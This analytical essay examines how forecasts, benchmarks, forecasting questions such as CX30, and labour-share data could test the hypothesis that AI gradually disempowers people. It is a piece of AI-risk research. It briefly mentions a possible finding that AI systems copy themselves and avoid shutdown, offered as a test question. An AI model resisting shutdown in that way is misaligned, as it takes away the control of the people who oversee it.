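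A forecast that is conditional on AI progress depends less on timing. The Forecasting Research Institute collects such forecasts through a project that *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes as monthly surveys of experts and the general public. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The institute surveyed them for the panel's ninth wave between 19 May and 10 June 2026.

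In the slow-progress scenario described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid-progress scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. *Introducing LEAP* earlier described the rapid scenario more concretely, with AI writing novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, doing years of research in days or weeks, outcompeting any human software engineer and developing new cancer cures by itself.

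For one question, experts estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. For slow AI progress, their median estimates were 0.08 per cent by 2030, 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. For rapid progress, they were 1, 5 and 10 per cent. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. Some of them expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before one on this scale could occur.

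Experts also forecast how many of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040. Two are now, China and Russia. With no assumption about AI progress, the median expert expected the number to stay about the same. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave roughly a 25 per cent chance of four or more and a 5 per cent chance of five or more.

Neither outcome is gradual disempowerment. Terrorists could use AI to cause a catastrophe of that size while institutions still served people well, and people could lose their influence without anyone dying. An authoritarian government is closer, especially on Duvenaud's reading, in which the danger is that states lose their reasons to serve citizens. But a ruler who takes power through surveillance is still a person in control of a state, and the change may be abrupt. A country could also keep holding fair elections and scoring well on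 existing measures of democracy while the winners had less and less to decide.

The result of the authoritarianism question could also raise concern much more than it could lower it. Suppose progress is rapid, and someone who believes in gradual disempowerment adopts the panel's 25 per cent while a sceptic gives 5 per cent. Four authoritarian states in 2040 would favour the believer's view by a likelihood ratio of five. Three or fewer would give a ratio of 0.75 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.79, which would barely change anyone's mind. If progress is slow, nobody will be able to check the forecasts for rapid progress.

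Deciding which scenario has come about is also hard. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* objects that respondents could choose among only three scenarios, slow, moderate and rapid, all set at the end of 2030. The institute had asked them to predict what share of the panel would pick each one in December 2030. The panel could therefore pick the rapid scenario even if AI had not cured any cancer, because the moderate description fitted even worse. A proponent could then say the real condition was never met.

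### Putting a limit on "not yet"

The main weakness of predictions tied to AI ability is that they allow that reply. Douglas's statement about AI that is "capable enough" is an extreme case. To rule out that reply, a prediction has to specify how to measure AI ability, what level counts, and how long institutions may then take to adopt the technology.

A proponent could predict a score of, say, 200 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Epoch AI, the research group that produces the index, explains that the scale is arbitrary. It set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 as anchor points, may revisit them, and recalculates all scores jointly when new data come in. The results can shift even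 for a model that hasn't changed. Claude Fable 5.1 has 164 points in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and 166 in the October newsletter of *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). A prediction would therefore have to specify a fixed version of the index, with its benchmarks and anchor points.

Even a frozen index would measure the wrong thing. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where modelling assumptions determine how far apart the scores are. A more serious problem is that a high score does not mean an employer can do without staff. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that top the index, met the standard the group would expect of an employee. Gradual disempowerment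 depends on institutions no longer needing people, so the threshold should be based on AI's ability to do real work.

A better starting point is the definition of AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers the panel's eighth wave. The AI must be commercially available. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, and running it must cost at most five times as much as equivalent human labour. The definition compares AI with human performance in 2025, so the standard does not rise as people improve with the help of AI. The cost limit is too loose for testing gradual disempowerment, though, because a firm has little reason to replace someone with software that costs five times as much. The test should require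 AI to cost no more than the person it replaces.

Even AI ability may become difficult to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. If tests become unreliable just as AI approaches the threshold, both sides will be able to dispute whether AI has crossed it. They should agree beforehand on a body whose decision they will accept.

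Five years is a reasonable time to allow for adoption, but it is an assumption, and harder to justify with data. Stewart (2026), in the early October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, and that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. That is a reason to expect quick adoption, but using AI every day is different from letting it make decisions. Before an organisation does that, it may have to rewrite contracts, change its procedures or wait for a new law.

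A single deadline also exaggerates the difference between four years and six. Proponents would do better to say how likely the effect is to have appeared after various delays. Suppose they put the probability of a measurable loss of influence at 20 per cent within two years of the threshold, 60 per cent within five and 90 per cent within ten. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the probability of the same loss under benign automation is 10 per cent throughout. All these figures are invented. If no loss has appeared after two years, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or 0.89, and "not yet" is a fair answer. After five years the ratio is 0.44, and after ten it is 0.11. Proponents could still say "not yet" after ten years, but by their own figures they should have lost most of their confidence.

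### Whether AI will reach the threshold in time

For a five-year allowance to finish by the end of 2036, AI has to reach the threshold by the end of 2031. Forecasters disagree about whether it will. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host who interviews AI researchers, would have said earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel 2026). Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, one of the critics who called stories of AI doom unfalsifiable, gives around a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces such AI before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040 (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel 2026).

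| Forecast | Level of ability | Date | Date plus five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Automates all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 | 2032 or earlier |
| Patel | At least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | About 2035 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | 2045 |
| Median expert on the panel | AGI as defined in the eighth wave | Median 2050, if before 2100 | 2055 |

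These levels of ability differ, so the dates are not strictly comparable. Still, a general test could be complete by 2036 under the first two forecasts, but probably not under the last two. The median expert on the panel gave an 80 per cent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if they did, a 25 per cent chance that they would agree by 2039. Together, these imply about a 20 per cent chance of agreement by 2039, and the chance by 2031 must be lower.

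The panel's dates are probably too late. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, while AI experts had underestimated it by less. In the panel's eighth wave, for example, experts forecast the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours, but before the survey closed, METR had already reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Still, underestimating progress on software tasks does not show how wrong the experts are about every office job, and Hong's results are a reason for caution about generalising from one to the other.

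Proponents can test the hypothesis before AI can do every job. If competition removes human influence, it should do so in one occupation after another as AI becomes good and cheap enough at each. A threshold for a single occupation is easier to test, and AI is likely to cross it earlier, but the result covers only part of the hypothesis.

### One prediction in each form

Home loans, the example from the six-step argument, can illustrate both kinds of prediction. Suppose a financial regulator sends lenders test applications that contain a mistake, such as a credit record that includes a stranger's debt. When a lender refuses the loan, the test applicant complains with proof, and the regulator records how often lenders reverse the refusal within 60 days. It uses the same kinds of mistake every year because the success rate of ordinary complaints would be misleading. That rate could fall just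 because better AI made fewer mistakes, leaving fewer complaints that deserved to succeed.

An example of a prediction tied to dates is that the share of loan refusals that lenders reverse will be at least 20 percentage points lower in 2036 than in 2027. This would be easy to check, but the result would be hard to interpret. The share might hold steady because AI was still poor at assessing loans, or fall because a few large banks had bought their competitors.

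The capability-indexed prediction is that, within five years, the share of refusals that are reversed will fall by at least 20 percentage points in markets with many competing lenders, relative to markets where the law requires an employee to decide complaints. The five years start on the day a named testing body finds that AI on the market outperforms a 90th-percentile loan officer of 2025 on at least 90 per cent of the job's tasks, at no more than a loan officer's cost. They run whether or not lenders adopt the AI, because proponents expect competition to make them adopt it. Comparing the two kinds of market helps to separate the effect of replacing people from an older decline that affects both.

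If proponents gave this fall a probability of 60 per cent and defenders of benign automation gave it 15 per cent, seeing it would have a likelihood ratio of four. Not seeing it would have a ratio of 0.4 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.47. Someone who started at even odds would then raise the probability that the mechanism operates in lending to 80 per cent after seeing the fall, or lower it to 32 per cent after not seeing it.

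If AI passes the loan-officer test by the end of 2031, the rate at which customers get mistakes corrected five years later would be evidence about gradual disempowerment. An unchanged rate in the most competitive markets would count against the hypothesis. A 20-point fall in those markets would count for it if the rate had held steady where the law kept an employee in charge of complaints. If AI still could not do a loan officer's job at the end of 2036, a steady rate would not test the mechanism, but it would be a good reason to distrust whoever had predicted a fall by that date.

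## A forecasting question on administrative disempowerment before 2030

At least one existing forecasting question, CX30, has "disempowerment" in its title and sets a date and numerical thresholds. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) published it in *Conditional Trees*, a report from the Forecasting Research Institute. The answer is Yes if, by 2030, AI systems have cut a substantial share of some country's people off from their money, elections, travel, the internet, or certain homes or jobs. The researchers wrote it as an early warning of human extinction and published it five months before Kulveit and colleagues first circulated their paper. Whether it can also test gradual disempowerment depends on what would produce a Yes.

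### From interviews to thresholds

The project ran from May 2022 to October 2023. In interviews of about an hour, 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named events that they thought at least 10 per cent likely and that would change this estimate greatly, usually upwards. By default, the interviewers asked about three dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. They offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions. Staff at the institute turned the answers into 75 questions.

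Eight superforecasters rated all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. They then spent around 20 minutes on each question in a shortlist of 13. CX30 made the shortlist because it ranked first in the quick round on how much its answer should narrow the disagreement between superforecasters and worried experts. A few of the researchers' colleagues stood in for the experts in that round. Eleven actual experts later answered random parts of the shortlist, so only five of them rated CX30.

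The expert who suggested CX30 imagined a "warning shot" in which AI put many people on something like a blacklist and left them "locked out of control of their own destiny", and the response was inadequate. The question writers replaced this scenario with five criteria, any one of which is enough for a Yes.

| What AI systems prevent | Who has to lose it, in one country | For how long | Comparison the researchers supplied |
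|---|---|---|---|
| Use of financial assets | At least 1% of the population, or domestic holders of assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP | A year | British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/20 over possible financial crime |
| Voting | At least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy | One national election | About 2.5% of voting-age Americans cannot vote because of a felony conviction |
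| Travel and movement | More than 3% of residents | Three months | 81,000 people were on the US No Fly List in 2016 |
| Use of the internet, or of legal parts of it | More than 10% of the population | Three months | None |
| Certain kinds or areas of housing or employment | More than 5% of citizens | A year | About 0.2% of Americans are on a sex offender registry |

Existing administrative practice is much closer to some of these thresholds than to others. Britain had about 67 million residents in 2020, so the 800,000 accounts would have exceeded 1 per cent of the population if each had belonged to a different resident. A Yes on the first criterion may therefore depend on whether such freezes last a year and whether software or a bank employee imposed them. By contrast, a travel ban in the United States would have to cover about 10 million people, more than a hundred times as many as the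 No Fly List did.

The criteria leave out the inadequate response, which was half of the expert's scenario. The minimum durations come closest to covering it, because a freeze that lasts a year is one that nobody lifted sooner, though perhaps nobody tried. The omission matters because gradual disempowerment and benign automation differ mainly in what happens when people try to correct a system.

### What 3.55 per cent measures

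McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by its value of information, which is how far the answer should change a forecaster's belief about extinction, averaged over the possible answers. If U is extinction by 2100 and C is a Yes on the question, the value of information is

P(C) × D[P(U if C), P(U)] + P(not C) × D[P(U if not C), P(U)]

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a new probability p is from an old one q:

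D[p, q] = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of extinction at 10 per cent and the probability of a Yes at 50 per cent. If a Yes would raise the extinction estimate to 15 per cent, a No must lower it to 5 per cent, because the two estimates must average 10 per cent. D is 0.0122 for the rise and 0.0167 for the fall. Each has a weight of one half, so the value of information is their average, 0.0145.

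That number is hard to interpret by itself, so the researchers divide it by the maximum value any information could have for this forecaster, which is the value of learning for certain whether extinction will happen. For a starting probability of 10 per cent, the maximum is 0.325, so the question scores 0.0145 ÷ 0.325, or 4.5 per cent. A score can therefore be small even when the answer would raise or lower someone's estimate by half.

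CX30's average score among the superforecasters was 3.55 per cent, the highest of any question for 2030. The highest-scoring of ten popular questions from forecasting platforms scored 0.28 per cent. It was about whether OpenAI would announce by mid-2027 that it had solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence.

One superforecaster accounts for most of CX30's lead. They put extinction at 0.1 per cent and a Yes at 0.5 per cent, but would have raised extinction to 10 per cent after a Yes. The formula gives these estimates a score of 25 per cent, so the other seven superforecasters must have averaged about 0.5 per cent. Three of those seven would not have changed their extinction estimate after a Yes, and one would have lowered it. CX30 also had the highest score of the 2030 questions among the five experts, at 1.26 per cent, but the samples were so small that no difference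 between any two questions was statistically significant.

All these scores concern extinction, which the researchers defined as a world population below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. Nobody rated CX30 as a sign that people were losing influence. A forecaster who expected people to end up powerless but comfortable might take a Yes as strong evidence of disempowerment without changing their estimate of extinction, in which case CX30's value of information would be zero for them.

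Another question in the study shows how much the choice of target matters. It was about whether, by 2050, charitable giving would fall dramatically in the United States, corruption would rise dramatically in the United States or Europe, or autocracy would rise dramatically worldwide. It scored about 0.25 per cent with both groups, and neither group thought on average that a Yes would make extinction more likely. But anyone testing gradual disempowerment would want to know about a large rise in corruption or autocracy. Researchers could use the same formula with loss of influence as U, but they would first have to define that outcome as precisely as they defined extinction.

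### Repression, advice and age checks

The question could resolve Yes because a government used AI to repress people. Suppose a ruler bans 4 per cent of the population from trains and planes and uses face recognition to enforce the ban. After three months this meets the movement criterion, even though the ruler chose the targets, can lift the ban and is getting the intended result. Rulers did the same with paper files and informers, so such a ban is quite possible even if gradual disempowerment is false. The ban would support the hypothesis if the ruler could impose it only because AI had replaced police officers who would have refused to enforce it, but the criteria don't require this.

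People could also lose a great deal of influence without the question resolving Yes. Suppose that by 2029 ministers in some democracy adopt nearly every budget an AI system proposes, judges adopt the sentences it recommends, and party leaders let it write their programmes. Everyone can still vote, travel, go online and use their bank account, so the answer is No. The criteria measure people's access to institutions, whereas gradual disempowerment is about whether taking part in them still changes anything. Duvenaud expects a comfortable early phase, so a No in 2030 would not surprise him.

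The internet criterion is also unclear. Suppose a country bars children under 16, who make up 18 per cent of its population, from social media, and the platforms use AI to estimate each user's age from their face or behaviour. Someone arguing for a Yes could say that social networks are a legal part of the internet and that AI is blocking the children. Someone arguing for a No could reply that parliament was responsible, that these children's access had become illegal, and that toddlers who never had an account have lost nothing. The criterion excludes parts of the internet that are illegal at the time, but does not specify whether that includes a legal service that a particular person is barred from using.

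Forecasters need an answer to this question, but it hardly matters for gradual disempowerment, because voters who dislike the law can elect a parliament that repeals it. A more useful question is how quickly an adult whom the software mistakes for a child can regain access.

Few people seem to have thought about such ambiguities. A public prediction market on Manifold, *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, used slightly edited criteria. It stood at 34 per cent when only five traders had taken part, so that figure deserves little weight.

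### How much an answer could change

The forecasts in *Conditional Trees* give a rough idea of how informative the answer to CX30 would be. The average probability of a Yes was 37 per cent among the five worried experts and 16 per cent among the sceptical superforecasters. If those figures were the probabilities under gradual disempowerment and under the alternatives, a Yes would have a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 and a No a ratio of 0.63 ÷ 0.84, or 0.75. A No would lower the probability of gradual disempowerment only from 50 to 43 per cent for someone who began at even odds. Even that shift is probably too large, because the two groups disagreed about many other things, and the answer would be evidence about those too.

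A Yes on CX30 could make the mechanism of gradual disempowerment more probable but permanent loss less probable, depending on how people responded. In the study, the experts thought extinction more than twice as likely with a warning shot as without one. This surprised one commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, because a shock could also make politicians and the public take the danger seriously. The institute replied that very few experts had answered, and that those experts might not expect this kind of event to prompt a useful response. In a related study, worried participants expected to lower their estimates after warning shots that killed many people or caused great damage.

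### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the related study, an adversarial collaboration in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven worried experts and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks in the spring of 2023 discussing whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent.

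According to the Forecasting Research Institute, one of the best questions it found should close about 5 per cent of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair. This is an average over the possible answers, and an unexpected answer could close more. One of the strongest questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Questions about AI's near-term economic effects, which are widely discussed, were not among the strong ones.

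If each new question closed 5 per cent of the remaining disagreement, it would take 14 questions to halve it. In practice it would take more, because the answers would partly reflect the same facts. A ten-year test is therefore unlikely to reconcile people's estimates of what happens by 2100. It is more likely to reconcile their views about mechanisms, because claims about mechanisms imply results in particular markets much sooner.

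One disagreement in the study is closely related to gradual disempowerment. Both groups thought AI would very probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 per cent among the sceptics and 88 per cent among the worried group. But their median dates for AI displacing humans as the main force determining the future were 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics.

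So the typical sceptic expects people to remain in charge for centuries after AI can do almost all cognitive work. Some sceptics argued that a long tail of tasks would still need humans, and that AI would need strong physical abilities as well as cognitive ones to do severe harm. The years after AI can do almost all cognitive work should be much more informative than the years before, which is another reason to tie a test to AI ability. If AI is still well short of that level in 2036, both groups would have expected people to remain in control.

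### The indexes at Metaculus

A set of questions might catch what CX30 misses. Hickman (2025), in *Announcing Indexes*, explains how the forecasting platform Metaculus combines forecasts on several questions into a number between −100 and 100. The creator of an index chooses the questions, how much weight each one gets, and whether a Yes raises or lowers the total. *Conditional Trees*, which Hickman co-wrote, partly inspired indexes, but the creator of an index does not have to define the larger question strictly and can set the weights by intuition instead of by value of information.

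Metaculus has an AI Diffusion Index, with 21 questions about how quickly society will adopt AI through 2030. It also lists an eight-question index on readiness for AGI in 2030 and a 40-question U.S. Democracy Threat Index. The diffusion index tracks only adoption, so it could at most help researchers judge whether AI had spread far enough for a test to begin.

The democracy index comes closer, because it concerns whether citizens, courts and legislatures can still restrain a government. Its questions include whether losing candidates will refuse to concede and whether federal officials will order law enforcement to ignore a court. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that built the index with Metaculus, lists the principles behind it, and none of them mentions AI. The index can also move a long way for reasons unrelated to AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat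 Index* reports that the forecast threat for 2027–28 peaked at 47 per cent in late 2025 and then fell to 39 per cent. It suggests orderly special elections and a grand jury's failure to indict Letitia James, an opponent of Donald Trump, as possible causes.

The index also does not provide a good baseline. Its creators chose the questions in 2025 and then checked how many of the events had already happened in earlier years. As Astral Codex Ten points out, they may have favoured new threats over familiar ones, which would make the past look better than it was. An older decline in influence would then be hard to see.

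Forecasters could connect the two indexes by predicting the level of threat to democracy if AI spreads quickly and if it spreads slowly. Comparing the two predictions would at least show whether they expect the speed of AI's spread to affect the threat. But the forecasts would cover only one country, and a good test would compare places where AI has replaced many officials with places where it has replaced few.

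### A better criterion

The best place to start is the part of the expert's scenario that the question writers left out. The first criterion in CX30 could compare orders to release people's money from accounts that software froze without an employee's approval with orders to release it from accounts that an employee decided to freeze. The answer would be Yes if, between 2027 and the end of 2036, banks and public agencies in democracies failed to restore access within 90 days at least 20 percentage points more often when software had frozen the account than when an employee had.

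Only orders from courts, regulators or legislatures would count, and researchers would compare orders that covered similar numbers of people. If there were fewer than 30 orders of either kind, the question would have no valid answer. The rule about an employee's approval replaces the vague condition that AI be "responsible".

Under this version, a freeze counts only if someone with authority has tried to reverse it. A ruler who defied the courts would probably do so whether software or an employee had chosen the accounts, so repression would raise the failure rates for both kinds of freeze by about the same amount, as would a general decline in respect for courts. The criterion would miss a country where judges followed AI advice so closely that they seldom ordered anything. But it would detect an institution that could no longer correct its own system because nobody who understood the accounts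 still worked there.

Suppose that, once software makes most decisions to freeze accounts, the probability of a Yes is 50 per cent under gradual disempowerment and 10 per cent under benign automation. These figures are invented, and proponents might prefer a figure lower than 50 because governments have withdrawn faulty decision systems before. A Yes then has a likelihood ratio of five and a No a ratio of 0.56. Someone who began at even odds would put gradual disempowerment at 83 per cent after a Yes and 36 per cent after a No.

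If institutions obeyed both kinds of order equally often in countries where software already made most of these decisions, that would be evidence against gradual disempowerment. If the failure rate were at least 20 percentage points higher for the accounts that software froze, that would be evidence for it. A No on the original CX30 would not settle the question, because people can lose their influence and still keep their bank accounts, passports and votes.

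## The share of income that goes to workers

People could keep their bank accounts, passports and votes even if employers stopped needing their work. The longest record of what employers pay for that work is the labour share, the percentage of a country's income that people receive for working. Kulveit and colleagues describe the American share as "remarkably stable at around 60%" for over a century, and expect it to drift towards zero if AI replaces workers. The share was in fact falling long before AI arrived, so before researchers can treat a lasting fall since then as good evidence for this prediction, they have to estimate how far the share would have fallen without AI.

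### The decline before AI

The figure of 60 per cent comes from the Penn World Table, an international collection of economic data. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes the American series in its FRED database as *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices* (2026). The series starts only in 1950, when the share was 62.8 per cent. The share was 64.9 per cent in 1970, dipped to about 60 per cent in the mid-1980s, recovered to 64 per cent in 2001 and fell to 56.8 per cent in 2023.

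Kulveit and colleagues mainly want to show that most income still goes to workers, and the share is stable enough for that even though it has varied by eight percentage points. But that variation is too large to ignore when testing whether AI is lowering the share. Someone who assumed a flat baseline of 60 per cent would blame AI for a decline that began two decades before ChatGPT.

Economists have proposed many causes for the fall in labour's share of income. Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014), in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, found that the share had fallen since the early 1980s in most countries and industries. They attributed about half of the decline to cheaper investment goods, such as computers, which led firms to use more capital and less labour. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, found that most of the American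 decline came from sales moving to a few dominant firms that spend less of their revenue on staff, rather than from changes inside the typical firm. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, put more weight on automation. On their account, it takes tasks away from people while the economy creates new ones, and after 1987 automation sped up while the creation of new tasks slowed. GDN Online adds weaker unions and globalisation.

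Part of the decline may come from accounting. *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (Rognlie, 2015) found that the long-run rise in capital's share, after subtracting depreciation, came entirely from housing. *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* (Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng, 2020) points to a change in how statisticians treat spending on software and research. They once counted it as a running cost but now count it as investment, which adds to measured income without adding to measured pay.

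These explanations imply different baselines. If a change in accounting caused the decline, the share should level off once the data fully reflect that change. If dominant firms caused it and are still growing, the share should keep falling even if AI has no effect.

### The record lows of 2026

The best-known American measure of workers' share of income covers businesses outside farming, which produce about three quarters of GDP. On this measure, the share was 63.9 per cent in the first quarter of 2000 (Popular Information, *A new low for American workers*). By the second quarter of 2026 it was 52.8 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). In the third quarter it was 1.6 per cent lower than a year before, or a little under one percentage point (FRED, *Nonfarm Business Sector*,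 2026). A broader measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, fell to 49.6 per cent in the same quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half.

Scheid (2026) attributes the decline partly to the adoption of AI. The official figures for the second quarter suggest a more ordinary cause. The labour share rises with hourly pay and falls with productivity and with the prices businesses charge. In the first estimates, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), hourly pay was growing at an annual rate of 2.7 per cent, productivity at 1.4 per cent and prices at 7.0 per cent:

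2.7 − 1.4 − 7.0 = −5.7 per cent a year

That rate, sustained for one quarter, accounts for the drop from 53.7 to 52.9 per cent (later revised to 52.8). If prices had been rising at 1.3 per cent, the share would not have changed. Inflation caused most of the drop, and pay may catch up later.

Hours worked in these businesses were also 0.2 per cent higher than a year earlier, and Indeed Hiring Lab found that the average working week had barely moved from about 34 hours. Gradual disempowerment depends on institutions no longer needing people, but the labour share can be at a record low while institutions need as much human work as before.

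The timing also makes it hard to blame AI for the recent fall. In the Penn World Table series, the share fell by 3.7 points between 2020 and 2023, but 2.9 of those points were lost by 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (New York Fed, Liberty Street Economics, 2026) notes that the sharp fall after the pandemic also followed earlier drops in the 2000s. AI may still have contributed since 2023, but the national figure alone can't show whether it did.

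### Why wages could rise first

Wages could be a misleading measure. In the simplified model shown in Figure 1 of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow for some years and then collapse shortly before AI can do everything. The figure is based on simulations by Korinek and Suh (2024). Their paper, *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divides all human work into small tasks that differ in complexity. In the simulations, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time. Finished goods need all the tasks, so the tasks that only people can do are a bottleneck.

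Automation pushes wages up by making the economy more productive, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. It also pushes wages down by moving people out of the automated tasks, so that more of them compete for the tasks that are left. Savings help to raise wages because they fund new machines and computers, which make human work scarcer by comparison. Korinek and Suh describe the result as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital.

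With the values they chose for their simulations, and one unit of labour, the labour share while human work is scarce is

labour share = (1 − a)² ÷ [(1 − a)² + a² ÷ K]

where a is the fraction of tasks that machines do and K is the stock of capital. Output is proportional to 1 divided by the expression in square brackets, and the wage is output times the labour share. Korinek and Suh start with 60.8 per cent of tasks automated and a capital stock of 4.6. Suppose that capital doubles while automation reaches 70 per cent, and then stays at that level while automation continues. (In the full simulations it keeps growing as people save.)

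| Tasks automated | Capital | Wage, with the start as 100 | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60.8% | 4.6 | 100 | 66% |
| 70% | 9.2 | 156 | 63% |
| 80% | 9.2 | 119 | 37% |
| 90% | 9.2 | 37 | 10% |

Rising wages in the early years do not count against the hypothesis on their own, because they are about as likely if it is true as if it is false (a likelihood ratio close to one). A worker in the second row might reasonably conclude from a 56 per cent rise that AI is good for workers, but cannot tell from that rise whether wages will keep rising.

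The third row is more useful because wages are still 19 per cent above where they started, but the labour share has fallen by nearly half. In this example the share is an earlier warning sign than the wage, but a falling share does not always mean that wages will fall. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) proves that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, automation that lowers the labour share can raise wages, and it estimates that further automation would now raise the average worker's wage. Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, in which wages rise indefinitely, also includes a small decline in the labour share.

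Even a collapse in wages need not be permanent. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarises two AGI scenarios, in which AI can do all tasks after 20 years or after 5. Wages collapse before full automation in both, after about three years in the faster one, and never regain their scarcity value. In another scenario, AI quickly automates a large batch of tasks but a long tail of difficult ones remains. Wages also collapse, but they start to recover around the ninth year, once enough capital has accumulated to make human work scarce again. An observer in year five could not tell from wages which scenario they were in. The paper also warns that automating too fast can lower wages even if full automation never arrives.

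A much better sign would be a labour share that stayed high after AI could do most tasks. In the formula, keeping the share at 60 per cent with 80 per cent of tasks automated requires a capital stock of 24, more than five times the starting level. Human work would then be the bottleneck in a very rich economy, and employers would badly need people. The labour share could also stay high because societies reserved some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", giving priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even when AI could do everything. People would need to have kept some influence to reserve these jobs, so this outcome would also count against the hypothesis for as long as it lasted.

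### Estimating what would have happened without AI

To estimate AI's effect, proponents and critics could agree now on a written projection of the labour share without AI for each year to 2036, then compare it with the actual share. The projection should use data only up to 2022, since later figures may already include some effect of AI. Agreeing in advance stops either side from choosing a convenient starting year once the results are known. The projection could still be wrong, and a war or a jump in oil prices would also move the labour share away from it.

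The other way is to score each occupation by how much of its work AI can do, then compare changes in highly exposed occupations with changes elsewhere. If employment grows by 5 per cent in the least exposed occupations and by 2 per cent in the most exposed, the estimated effect is a loss of 3 percentage points. A recession or an older decline in workers' bargaining power cancels out if it affects both groups equally.

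The comparison assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without AI. This may be false, because programmers and plumbers, for example, differ in more than their exposure to AI. People who lose exposed jobs may take unexposed ones, and if they push down pay there, the wage gap will understate the damage. An effect that reaches every occupation equally would not appear in the comparison.

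### What studies of employment have found

The best-known evidence of damage concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records on millions of workers from ADP, the largest payroll provider in the United States. They found that, after adjusting for other changes at each firm, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed between late 2022 and mid-2025. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI tends to do the work instead of helping someone do it. Pay changed much less than employment.

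Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, so some of these jobs might have disappeared anyway. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a similar pattern when they left out technology firms and computer occupations, which weakens that explanation. Young workers may still be the first affected when industries exposed to AI slow down for any reason.

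*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. When the surveys were done, in late 2023 and 2024, chatbots were widely used and saved their users about 3 per cent of their time on average. But workers who adopted them, or whose employers encouraged their use, had the same earnings and hours as the others, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent.

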